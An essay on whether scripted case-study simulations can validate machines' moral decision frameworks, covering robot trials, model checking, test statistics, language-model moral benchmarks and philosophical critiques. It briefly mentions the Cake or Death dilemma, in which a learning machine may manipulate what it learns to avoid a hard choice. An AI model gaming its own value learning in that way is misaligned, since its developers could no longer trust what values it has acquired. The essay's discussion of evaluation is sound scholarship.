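# Can case-study simulations validate a moral decision framework?

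## What is a case-study simulation of a moral decision framework?

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, 2024). The field combines computer science and moral philosophy, and it also tries to build machines that act ethically. Much of the work consists of building moral decision frameworks. A moral decision framework ("framework" for short) is a specified procedure that a machine uses to rank or select actions on moral grounds. The procedure may consist of rules, numerical weights, a model that has learned from examples, or a mixture of these. One framework advises nurses on what to do when a patient refuses treatment. Another selects whichever of a pilotless aircraft's possible plans violates the fewest ethical principles.

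A case-study simulation is a test in which developers write one or a few situations that pose a moral problem, run their framework on them, in software or with a robot on a staged set, and report what it chose. They do this to give other people some reason to believe that the framework works. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the simulation of ethical dilemmas the most popular way of evaluating such frameworks. A good choice is presumably some evidence in the framework's favour, but it is harder to say how much evidence, and of what, because the machine will eventually have to act among people and events that nobody scripted.

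### The parts of a simulation

One example is a set of robot trials that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield published in 2018. Their framework was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. According to Nallur, Vanderelst and Winfield gave a negative score to any predicted state of the world that broke a law, with the largest penalty for breaking the first law and the smallest for the third.

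*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which two humanoid robots, one of them playing a human, travelled to different locations, some of which were dangerous. A test case like this, whose facts, options and stakes the author fixes in advance, is a scripted dilemma. The other robot's options were whatever behaviours its ordinary controller could propose at that moment. Its model of consequences was a program called a consequence engine. Every few seconds, the program simulated what would happen to the robot and the "human" if the current plan went ahead, and it interrupted the plan if it predicted a violation.

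The last element is the standard of correctness, which the evaluator judges decisions against. It can be a theory, a panel of experts, a survey, a law or an outcome. Zhong and colleagues report that the robot adhered to the Three Laws in the scenarios, so the Three Laws supplied both the framework and the standard for judging it.

Most simulations start partway through a decision. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, divides a machine's moral choice into identifying the available options, evaluating each one, comparing them and choosing. In a simulation, the author has often done the first step, and some of the second, before the machine starts. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the case in some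 way by hand first.

### A worked example: the patient who refuses her medicine

Refusal of treatment is an old test case in the field. In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx, an advisory program that could handle it. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that might save her life. The program would advise the nurse to try again to change her mind, on the grounds that the patient may not foresee the consequences of refusing, and so has not decided with full autonomy. The nurse could ignore the advice. According to Nallur, the program was a proof of concept that nobody tested in place with human users.

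*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) still uses the case. A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, she rejects it, and the robot has to decide whether to try again or accept her answer as final. It estimates the risk to her from two inputs, the severity of her condition and her mental state. The paper mentions other parameters that a robot could consider, such as physiological signs of well-being, but leaves them out to keep the case study simple.

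The version below is constructed, with invented numbers small enough to check by hand. A care robot offers a patient her medicine and she says no. The framework allows two actions, and scores them like this:

- notify the doctor = 2 × harm prevented − 1 × autonomy overridden
- accept the refusal = 0

The robot takes the action with the higher score. The weights make one unit of harm count as much as two units of autonomy. The framework's author then scripts two dilemmas and fills in the numbers.

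| Refused medicine | Harm prevented | Autonomy overridden | Score for "notify the doctor" | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 1 | 3 | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 | accept the refusal |
| Heart drug | 4 | 3 | 2 × 4 − 3 = +5 | notify the doctor |

The demonstration has all five parts, though some are minimal. The model of consequences is only a column of numbers that the author entered by hand. The standard of correctness is the author's own view that skipping a painkiller concerns only the patient, while skipping a heart drug also concerns the doctor. Most readers would probably share that view, which is a large part of why the demonstration is persuasive.

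The researchers might report that their framework balances the duty to prevent harm against respect for autonomy, that it honoured the patient's refusal when little was at stake and stepped in when a lot was, and that its decisions matched the expected outcomes 100% of the time. That figure would be based on only two cases, and the expected outcomes were what the researchers themselves expected.

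Published reports can look much like this, on a larger scale. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot that has to settle conflicts between the requests of two users. The researchers ran it in Gazebo, a robot simulator, where the robot stood in front of two rooms, one for each request, and drove to the room of the user who had prevailed. They generated ten fictional users, each with up to ten possible conditions and six dispositions that expressed the user's ethical priorities. In all 90 cases, the outcome matched the ground truth and fitted the preferences in the users' profiles. This is evidence that the negotiation code worked in these cases, but it doesn't show whether a real person would have accepted the outcome, because a fictional user has no preferences beyond those in the profile.

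### Verification, validation and two kinds of validity

Engineers and psychologists have separate words for the different things a successful run might establish, and the medicine example is simple enough to show how those things differ.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. For the care robot, that means checking that the code computes 2 × harm − autonomy and notifies the doctor when the result is above zero. If someone typed a plus sign instead of the minus, the robot would call the doctor about the painkiller, since 2 + 3 = 5. Nallur points out that a small change in the code of the Asimov robot, even a typo, could completely reverse its priorities. Careful verification would also reveal that the specification has no rule for ties. With harm 2 and autonomy 4, for example, the score for notifying is 0, the same as for accepting.

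For larger systems, researchers use model checking, in which a program works through every possible execution of a model of the system to confirm that some property always holds. This can be slow, and Nallur cites a team that needed four days to verify four properties of a pilotless aircraft. Tolmeijer and colleagues also note that any such proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

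Validation means checking that what the system does is adequate for its intended use. The care robot could pass every verification test and still fail validation. The weight of 2 may be too high for a competent adult who has thought her decision over. The list of options may also be too short. A patient who refuses the heart drug because it makes her dizzy needs someone to ask her why, and the robot has no action for that. The two published versions of the case offer a different pair of options, persuading again or giving up, so good results on them would not show whether a robot calls a doctor at the right time. Validation needs a standard of correctness from outside the specification, and people dispute what that standard should be.

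Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The imaginary write-up claimed that the framework balances harm against autonomy, but the autonomy score is 3 in both rows of the table. A robot with no notion of autonomy and the single rule "notify the doctor if harm exceeds 2" would make the same two choices and also score 100%. The two cases may therefore measure whether a robot responds to harm, but they can't measure whether it balances harm against autonomy.

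External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for other cases, people and settings. The heart-drug result concerns one imagined patient. The two runs give no evidence about whether it would also hold for a man with early dementia, or in a private home at night where the doctor's number leads to an answering machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a logic-based machine may be perfectly consistent internally and still need an evaluation to show that it acts as expected in different cases.

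The literature doesn't always use the words this way. Dennis and colleagues observe that machine ethics has tended to focus on validating how well a machine implements a particular moral theory. In the terms above, that is mostly verification, with the theory as the specification. Readers who see "we validated our framework on a case study" therefore have to work out which of the four is meant.

### How common the practice is

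In the most careful count, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. They sorted the evaluations into four groups. A test compares the machine's output with a ground truth, which may come from ordinary people, experts or laws. A proof shows by logic or model checking that the machine meets its specification. An informal evaluation consists of one or more example scenarios, or a remark that the results of a few tasks look reasonable. The last group contains papers in which they found no evaluation.

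Over half of the papers had only an informal evaluation or none. The rest used either tests or proofs, in about equal numbers. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that an example scenario gives a first indication of what a machine can do, and may be all one can ask of a mainly theoretical paper, but that it doesn't cover all possible situations or give a complete picture of performance. They also found that the field had no benchmarks, or shared sets of cases for comparing machines.

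The survey's figure of "over half" includes papers with no evaluation at all and leaves out some staged trials, such as the Vanderelst and Winfield robots, which the survey lists among the tests. The share of the field that relies on a handful of scripted cases could therefore be higher or lower.

Five years later, Zhong and colleagues found much the same. Researchers often set their own criteria and test their systems on scenarios they designed themselves. The field has no standard metric, and the ethical problems in different papers are often impossible to compare. Many papers present no evaluation. This was true of nearly 50% of the papers examined that take a top-down approach, which starts from rules or principles that a person has written down. Most of the papers whose systems learn from examples did include some evaluation. Unlike the earlier survey, Zhong and colleagues don't count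 walking the reader through a scenario as an evaluation. They also chose papers to represent the field, without trying to cover all of it, so the two sets of figures can't show a trend.

In more recent work, Dennis and colleagues still describe machine ethics as a field of toy examples and small prototypes without agreed standards. Several groups have published benchmark sets for it, including text-based adventure games with moral annotations and a simulated electricity grid, but as far as Dennis and colleagues know, nobody outside the teams that made these sets is using them. Research on large language models has produced many benchmarks, some with over a thousand dilemmas, but most of these test a model's moral judgement of a text without putting the model in a position to act.

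This is partly for practical reasons. Nallur notes that studies with real users are expensive to run on a large scale, and that a simulation can serve as a first-level check. Of the ten implementations he compares in detail, three were evaluated only by simulation, one only with users, two with both, and four with neither. Dilemmas also appeal to engineers, who want something neutral and objective to test against, and he expects engineers to keep using them as long as nobody proposes an alternative.

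Researchers who use a ready-made dilemma tend to choose from the same few, and Nallur lists four. The most popular is the Trolley Problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley must steer onto one of two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. In the Burning Room, a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object, without knowing how much its owner values the object or having time to find out. In Cake or Death, a robot must choose between baking a cake and killing someone. This dilemma is meant to expose a flaw in machines that are still learning their values, which may manipulate what they learn to avoid the hard choice. The Lying Dilemma involves a health-care robot that could use lies and guilt to get a patient to exercise.

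A fifth case, which Dennis and colleagues quote from earlier work by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, is closer to the medicine example. Hal and Carla are diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some soon. Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. The machine has to judge whether he may break in and take it. Unlike the care robot, it only gives advice, and Hal would have to break in himself.

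## What does passing a simulated case show?

Suppose a framework handles Hal's case sensibly, along with eleven others that its developers wrote. The developers would like to conclude that it will also choose well when real people depend on it. That takes four further premises:

1. The run was faithful to the framework, so the choices came from the procedure that the developers describe.
2. The verdicts were right.
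3. The cases represent the situations the machine will meet in use.
4. The framework chose as it did for reasons that carry over to those situations.

Any of these four premises could be false even though the results were good. Someone who is fairly confident in each premise should be a good deal less confident that all four are true. As an illustration, if each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a premise is false, the framework might still do well in use, but the simulation wouldn't be the reason to expect it.

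### Which premises can a simulation support?

A simulation helps most with checking faithfulness, because developers can compare the program's choices with what the written procedure requires. Whether it reveals an error still depends on the case. Only the painkiller case exposes the mistyped plus sign in the care robot's formula, because in the heart-drug case the robot notifies the doctor with or without the typo. Errors can also arise before anyone writes code, since a program can correctly follow a procedure based on a misreading of Kant. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory if they don't consult a philosopher.

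A simulation can't supply the standard for judging whether the framework's verdicts were right. It also can't show that its cases represent the situations that arise in actual use, since a run contains no information about the situations it leaves out. The developers of a care robot would have to find out from hospitals and homes what patients refuse, how often and why.

A simulation can partly support the premise about reasons if developers change one feature at a time. For example, a third constructed medicine case could distinguish the robot that weighs harm against autonomy from the one that only checks whether harm exceeds 2. Suppose the patient who refuses the heart drug has thought about it for months, so that calling the doctor would override her autonomy by 9 units. The weighing robot gets 2 × 4 − 9 = −1 and accepts her refusal, while the other robot still calls the doctor. When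 a framework consists of explicit rules, developers can also look for its reasons in the code. Finding them is much harder with a model that has learned from examples.

### The robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described one of the field's early robot trials, which used the first version of the consequence engine. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), that version evaluated every action available to the robot, while the later version, which Vanderelst and Winfield built for their humanoid robots, sampled only some of them.

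The 2014 paper starts with an imagined scene in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and scores the danger to both parties, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
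| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then chooses an action using a short rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it does something that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it does whatever is least dangerous for the human. Here, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, although it could have stayed perfectly safe by standing still.

For the physical trials, the researchers used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One robot, called A after Asimov, had the engine. Another, H, played the human. H drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it could not detect the hole.

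The engine started afresh every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each cycle, enough to follow about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. It ran on a laptop that communicated with A over Wi-Fi, and a tracking system supplied everyone's position. The engine assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. Its model of the arena was pre-programmed and fixed, so A couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings.

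The researchers had so many actions to compare that they replaced the small table with a sum of scores. One score favoured moving A towards its goal, and a stronger one favoured moving it towards any robot in danger.

In the first trial, A was alone, and its goal was placed so the direct route led through the hole. A went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H set off straight for the hole. A left its route and drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away. This also worked every time, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs for either trial.

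In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) recalls that the team began to write up these results but wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a third robot, H2, to act as a second human. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole, and both headed for it. The team decided not to give A a rule for choosing between them, because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and because they wanted to see what A would do in a balanced dilemma.

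In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had enough time to save one. In the videos, the researchers saw A start towards one robot, turn almost immediately towards the other and reach neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering.

The engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next, so presumably nothing committed A to finishing a rescue it had begun. This helped in the second trial, where, according to the paper, starting fresh each cycle corrected A's prediction errors as it approached H. The lack of memory probably made A more reliable with one human but less reliable with two.

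The 19 runs in which A saved someone are also less reassuring than they seem, because Winfield and colleagues attribute them to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one person first, and A went to that person. Since chance made the choice, there is no reason to expect A to do as well when chance doesn't favour one person. Anyone who saw a video of just one of these runs would think the robot had chosen someone and saved them.

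### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Repeating the second trial a thousand times would not have revealed the dithering, because the robot dithers only when there are two humans. In the third trial, one failed run was enough to refute the claim that the robot saves a human whenever it has time.

Learning from a failure also requires weaker assumptions than learning from a pass. The case doesn't have to be typical of use, as long as it could happen. The standard of correctness can be very rough, since almost every moral theory implies that saving one person is better than hesitating until both fall in.

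Failing an easy case can be much stronger evidence about a framework than passing it. Suppose half of all frameworks are sound and half are defective. On an easy case, a sound framework passes 98% of the time, failing occasionally because of an equipment glitch, and a defective one passes 90% of the time. If a framework passes, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 52%. If it fails, the probability drops to 17%. A pass would be much stronger evidence in a severe test, meaning one that a defective framework would probably fail.

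A failure may come from the tracking system or the Wi-Fi connection rather than the framework. The 14 failures in 33 runs also can't be used to estimate how often such a robot would fail in a real street, because the researchers arranged the starting positions to make the choice as hard as possible.

### What simulation is good for

The trials were worth running even where they prove little about deployment. They showed that a simple robot, aided by a laptop, can work through about 30 possible futures every half second and act on the result, which would be difficult to establish on paper. Because the hole was virtual and the "humans" were robots, the team could also observe 14 double failures without anyone getting hurt.

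Simulations are also useful for comparisons. In the first two trials A had the same starting position and goal, so its detour in the second must have been a response to H. Developers can compare two designs in the same way. For example, they could add a rule that A must finish one rescue before it starts another, and run both versions from the same positions to see whether the dithering stops. This is easier in software, which can repeat a situation exactly, than with physical robots, since Winfield points out that no two of their runs are identical.

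Programming a moral theory can also reveal gaps in it, because the programmer has to answer questions that a philosopher might leave open. For example, the short rule about the hole refers to "the human" and doesn't cover cases with two humans. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention several researchers who want to implement ethics partly because they expect to understand ethical theory better by doing so.

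Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a post about the consequence engine, suggests that if consequences matter morally at all, the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

### What model checking adds

Zhong and colleagues divide methods for evaluating ethical machines into empirical and formal ones. The robot trials were empirical. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) then tried a formal method, model checking, on the same kind of engine.

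Their checker worked on Java programs, so they wrote a new version of the engine in a small language that runs on Java. This version gives humans priority over robots, so it first keeps only the actions with the least serious predicted outcomes for the humans, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The checker also needed a finite number of situations, so a five-by-five grid replaced the physical arena, with the hole in the middle and the robot and two humans along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

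Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human who needed help. They did prove the weaker result that whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

They proved this for each of the two humans, which is surprising, since the robot can't rescue both at once. The proofs succeeded because of an accident of the layout. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second one. The theorem doesn't cover a human whom the robot has no safe path to. According to a second program, which calculates probabilities, the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell in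 with a probability of 0.71875.

The robot in the model always saved at least one human, while the physical robot saved nobody in 14 of its 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in one step and so has no time to dither, and to differences in how the humans move.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine by itself, without the grid. It chose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered every one. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. They proved similar theorems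 about the other outcomes. Staged runs could not establish this so thoroughly, and it is very good evidence that the engine is faithful, meaning that it has the priorities its designers intended.

The theorems are weaker evidence about the robot because they are about the new program, while the e-pucks ran the original Python program, which added up scores. Dennis and colleagues point out that such a sum behaves like a strict order of priority if the weights are suitable, and that the original program used such weights, but their proof doesn't cover that program.

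The theorems are also about predicted outcomes, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop at the edge, the engine can satisfy every theorem while she falls in. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't check whether an action will leave it with only bad options later. A robot that keeps turning back and forth could comply with the theorems at every half-second step, because each turn is the action predicted to be best for the humans at that moment.

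Finally, somebody has to decide the priorities beforehand. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't derive them from first principles or adjust them to the context. For instance, it can't express that a robot may come a little too close to a human if that is the only way to avoid its own destruction. The proof guarantees that the engine will follow the priorities it is given, even if they are wrong.

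### How many passes would be enough?

Suppose evaluators draw *n* cases at random from those a machine will meet in use, and the machine gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

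The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Passes without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (over 100%) | 78% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Twelve passes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, though the true rate could be far lower. A framework that gets one case in ten wrong still has a 28% chance of passing all twelve. A care robot with that failure rate would make about one mistake a day if it dealt with a hypothetical ten refusals a day. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the evaluators would need 299 passes and no failures.

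Even the 22% bound requires a random sample of cases. A developer who thinks up twelve cases hasn't drawn them at random from the situations in which her framework will be used, so she can't calculate a bound. If she happened to avoid the kinds of case that the framework handles badly, it could pass all twelve and still fail half the time in use.

Cases also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the twelve cases are three situations with the names and details changed, and the framework treats all versions of a situation alike. Then the evaluators have three independent results, and the bound is 63%. The service robot that settled 90 conflicts between users would have a bound of 3.3% if the conflicts had been independent cases from real homes, but all 90 came from the same ten fictional users.

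Repeating a case adds even less. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of 1,000 separate requests to each of two OpenAI models about the Trolley Problem and the Footbridge Dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge. The results show precisely how each model answers those two questions, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but they cover only two moral problems.

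### Right answers from familiar text

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of human writing. Some of that writing is about moral dilemmas, which makes it particularly hard to tell why a model gave the right answer. Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, call this the facsimile problem and define it as the possibility that models imitate reasoning without genuine understanding.

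Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the difference between moral performance and moral competence to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance means producing appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Language models have essentially memorised the internet, including test questions that researchers designed for humans and commentary on the answers. A model could therefore answer such a question well from memory, without moral competence.

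Famous dilemmas are the most likely to appear in a language model's training text, so the field's habit of reusing a few well-known cases is a bigger problem than it used to be. The Bristol engine had no text about holes to repeat. If a language model declines to push the large man off the bridge, it may have reasoned about what is wrong with using a person to stop the trolley, or it may be repeating the most common answer in its training text.

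Patients would be just as well off with an imitation of moral reasoning if it led to good decisions everywhere. But the evidence for it comes from cases that resemble the training text, and nobody knows how far its success extends beyond them. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance on a large scale, which is why they want tests for it.

Few existing tests look for it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that most check whether a model matches human judgements on curated scenarios.

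Haas and colleagues recommend questions that a model can't have seen before. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own son's half-brother. They also recommend varying the details of each question, including some that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't. For example, deceiving one's spouse is more acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. The format matters too. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

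In the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues used novel scenarios. Several models were worse than humans at identifying the morally relevant features, reversing the result of the first experiment. We would expect this drop if the models had been relying on familiar text, but harder scenarios could also produce it.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether models make the same choices when a scenario is reworded. They gave nine leading models three scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and must make one decision. In one, it monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, with the same facts and figures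 in different words, and five levels of stakes. They ran each combination 100 times.

In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing the stakes shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. The scenarios were scripted, with two options and one moment of decision, but a developer who tried only one wording would still have missed this variation. Success in one scenario also didn't predict success in another, which weakens any inference from a few good cases.

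*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) disputes some of the negative findings about the models. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates current systems as probably above the median human at moral reasoning, and invites sceptics to try the best models on dilemmas from their own lives. Using personal dilemmas avoids the textbook cases. But people have long written to advice columns about their families, so a dilemma that is new to the person facing it can still closely resemble many in the model's training data.

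## What standard can a simulated decision be marked against?

A simulation can't supply its own standard of correctness, so developers have to find one elsewhere. In image recognition, they use labels that people have attached to pictures. In *A Category Mistake*, a post for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Travis LaCroix mentions a study that found errors in nearly 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of over 14 million images. Researchers can find such errors by looking at the picture again, but it is much less clear what people should look at when they disagree about the label "morally right".

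### Are dilemmas the wrong kind of test?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that developers who validate machines with moral dilemmas are making a category mistake, treating one kind of thing as if it were another. He first describes how philosophers use dilemmas. They present a case, note how people react, then change a feature and see whether the reaction changes. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push a man in front of it, although each action kills one person and saves five. Philosophers then look for an explanation of the difference. Philippa Foot's was that our duties not to harm people typically outweigh our duties to help them. Her real subject was abortion, and trolleys were useful because few readers already have strong feelings about them.

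LaCroix reads a conclusion like Foot's as conditional: if you have roughly the intuitions Foot describes, her principle explains why. It doesn't follow that diverting the trolley is right, and someone with different intuitions has neither made an error nor refuted Foot. LaCroix concludes that a dilemma is designed to have no right answer.

Developers need an answer key, and LaCroix thinks they often use survey data as one. If most respondents would rather save five people than one, the developers mark the machine correct for saving the five. They wanted to know what is right in that situation, but as LaCroix writes in his blog post, they have only found out what most respondents say they prefer.

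LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about accidents with self-driving cars. Edmond Awad, one of its authors, said its purpose was purely descriptive. A month after the results came out, he and two of his co-authors published a proposal for automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes on dilemmas.

The claim that dilemmas have no right answer doesn't fit the trolley cases well. They are puzzling because most people agree about each case but can't easily say why the two answers differ. This agreement is still a fact about the respondents, though, so LaCroix's point about survey data still holds.

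He also concedes in a footnote that if philosophers had determined that some theory was correct, such as one that adds up utilities, developers could use dilemmas for validation, because the theory would supply the answers. Nobody has determined this. The concession suggests that "category mistake" is too strong, since no discovery in ethics could repair a true category mistake. The problem seems to be that developers lack a set of correct answers, which people may be able to supply in some cases.

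### Benchmarks without ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2025), arguing that an ethics benchmark is impossible. Benchmarking requires a ground truth, so anyone who benchmarks ethics tacitly assumes moral realism, the view that some moral facts don't depend on what anybody thinks. They must also assume that we can discover these facts.

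Many philosophers reject moral realism. Non-cognitivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and, like a cheer, is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. If either camp is right, there are no moral facts for a machine's answers to match. LaCroix and Luccioni claim that researchers aren't entitled to take realism for granted, but they don't claim that it is false.

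This is a good argument for modesty, but it doesn't show that measurement is impossible. If moral realism is contested, so is the claim that there is nothing to measure. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue, without relying on metaethics, that the world contains far too many rare situations for any dataset to cover, and that a moral mistake in a rare situation can be disastrous. This coverage problem is serious, but it affects every test of a machine that acts in the open world, including tests of whether a car can brake.

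They also consider the objection that moral benchmarks may not need moral facts, since a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras even though unicorns don't exist. They call the analogy faulty because the pictures of unicorns do exist, and developers check the program against those. An anti-realist could answer that people's moral judgements exist as well. A benchmark built on those judgements would measure agreement with them, but it would still be an open question whether that is worth measuring.

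### What can developers say in reply?

One reply is Nallur's observation that engineers need an objective test and have no alternative to dilemmas. The need is real, but it doesn't show that dilemmas measure the right thing. The reply does put some pressure on critics to suggest an alternative. LaCroix briefly advises that researchers should choose proxies that represent the true target and should know what they are measuring. He admits that finding such proxies will take much more work.

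The anti-realist replies that if there are no moral facts, social acceptance is as close as anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour, so a survey is the right tool. LaCroix answers that this is true but beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring moral facts when they are measuring opinions. His objection therefore applies to a developer who writes "our car is ethical", but not to one who writes "our car's choices match those of most respondents". He worries that companies will be tempted to make the first claim, since buyers are likely to trust a product more if they think it has moral principles.

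The best reply is probably that many moral questions aren't dilemmas. Dennis and colleagues point out that people who are thinking of deploying a machine mostly want to know whether it has basic moral competence. They want to know, for example, whether a car will drive safely or as fast as it can, whether a health-care system will put a patient's welfare ahead of its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies, and whether a household robot will stop what it is doing to keep a child from falling down the stairs. Hardly anyone disputes what the machine should do in these cases.

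LaCroix's concession was about a single settled theory, but developers don't need to know which theory is correct when all the serious candidates agree. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves say that different theories often prescribe the same action. An error theorist would still deny it is a fact that the robot should catch the child, but it's hard to see what a developer should do differently as a result.

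This reply is limited, because passing an easy case is only weak evidence that a framework is sound. For harder cases, Dennis and colleagues would like benchmarks to express a range of acceptable outcomes, as they don't assume that there is one correct output. In Hal's case, for example, a benchmark might accept advice either to break in for the insulin or not to, but reject advice to attack Carla.

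### Fidelity to a theory

Developers who implement a moral theory can mark the machine's decisions against that theory. A pass verifies that the machine follows the theory in the cases tested, but the value of that result depends on how good the theory is.

Moral theories disagree most about the cases that developers like to simulate. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend both diverting the trolley and pushing the man, because doing so maximises utility. Kant's ethics forbids pushing the man because that uses him as a means, and philosophers dispute whether it also forbids diverting the trolley. A machine that pushes him is therefore right under those forms of utilitarianism and wrong under Kant's ethics.

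A theory can also fail to give an answer. LaCroix notes that utilitarianism may give a straightforward answer when the choice is between one person and a group, but that it's far less obvious how to calculate the future utility of a doctor's life compared with a criminal's. According to Dennis and colleagues, Kant's imperative offers little guidance on how to weigh someone's health against her privacy. Someone then has to choose the answer, and the test measures agreement with that person. If the same person wrote the framework, the test can become circular.

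### Agreement with ethicists

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson had experts supply the answers. Their medical advice program MedEthEx derived general rules from training cases, and Nallur reports that the goal was to find rules that trained biomedical ethicists would accept. Their later program GenEth, which they used for a health-care robot, represents each possible action by the duties it satisfies or violates. It learns how to rank actions from cases and answers that ethicists provide, then applies the ranking to situations outside the training cases.

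*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes one way to test such a program, the ethical Turing test. The program and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the program passes if its choices are sufficiently similar to hers. A pass shows that the program has captured this ethicist's judgement on these cases. It means more if she didn't help train the program, since otherwise the program may just have learned her opinions in training.

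"Sufficiently similar" should be defined by a numerical threshold, and that threshold should depend on how often ethicists agree with one another. Suppose two ethicists answer a set of yes-or-no cases and agree on 80% of them. On the other 20%, a program can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. A score of 88% would therefore be excellent, but a reader can't tell that without knowing how often the ethicists agree.

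Ethicists disagree a lot about theories, but they may agree more about cases in a field they know well. They also know things that the public doesn't, such as how patients who refuse treatment tend to feel about it later. Expert agreement is therefore probably a better standard for a medical adviser than for a robot in a trolley problem.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. The conversation is restricted to morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it. This version is attractive because the judge only has to identify the human, which bypasses disagreements about ethical standards.

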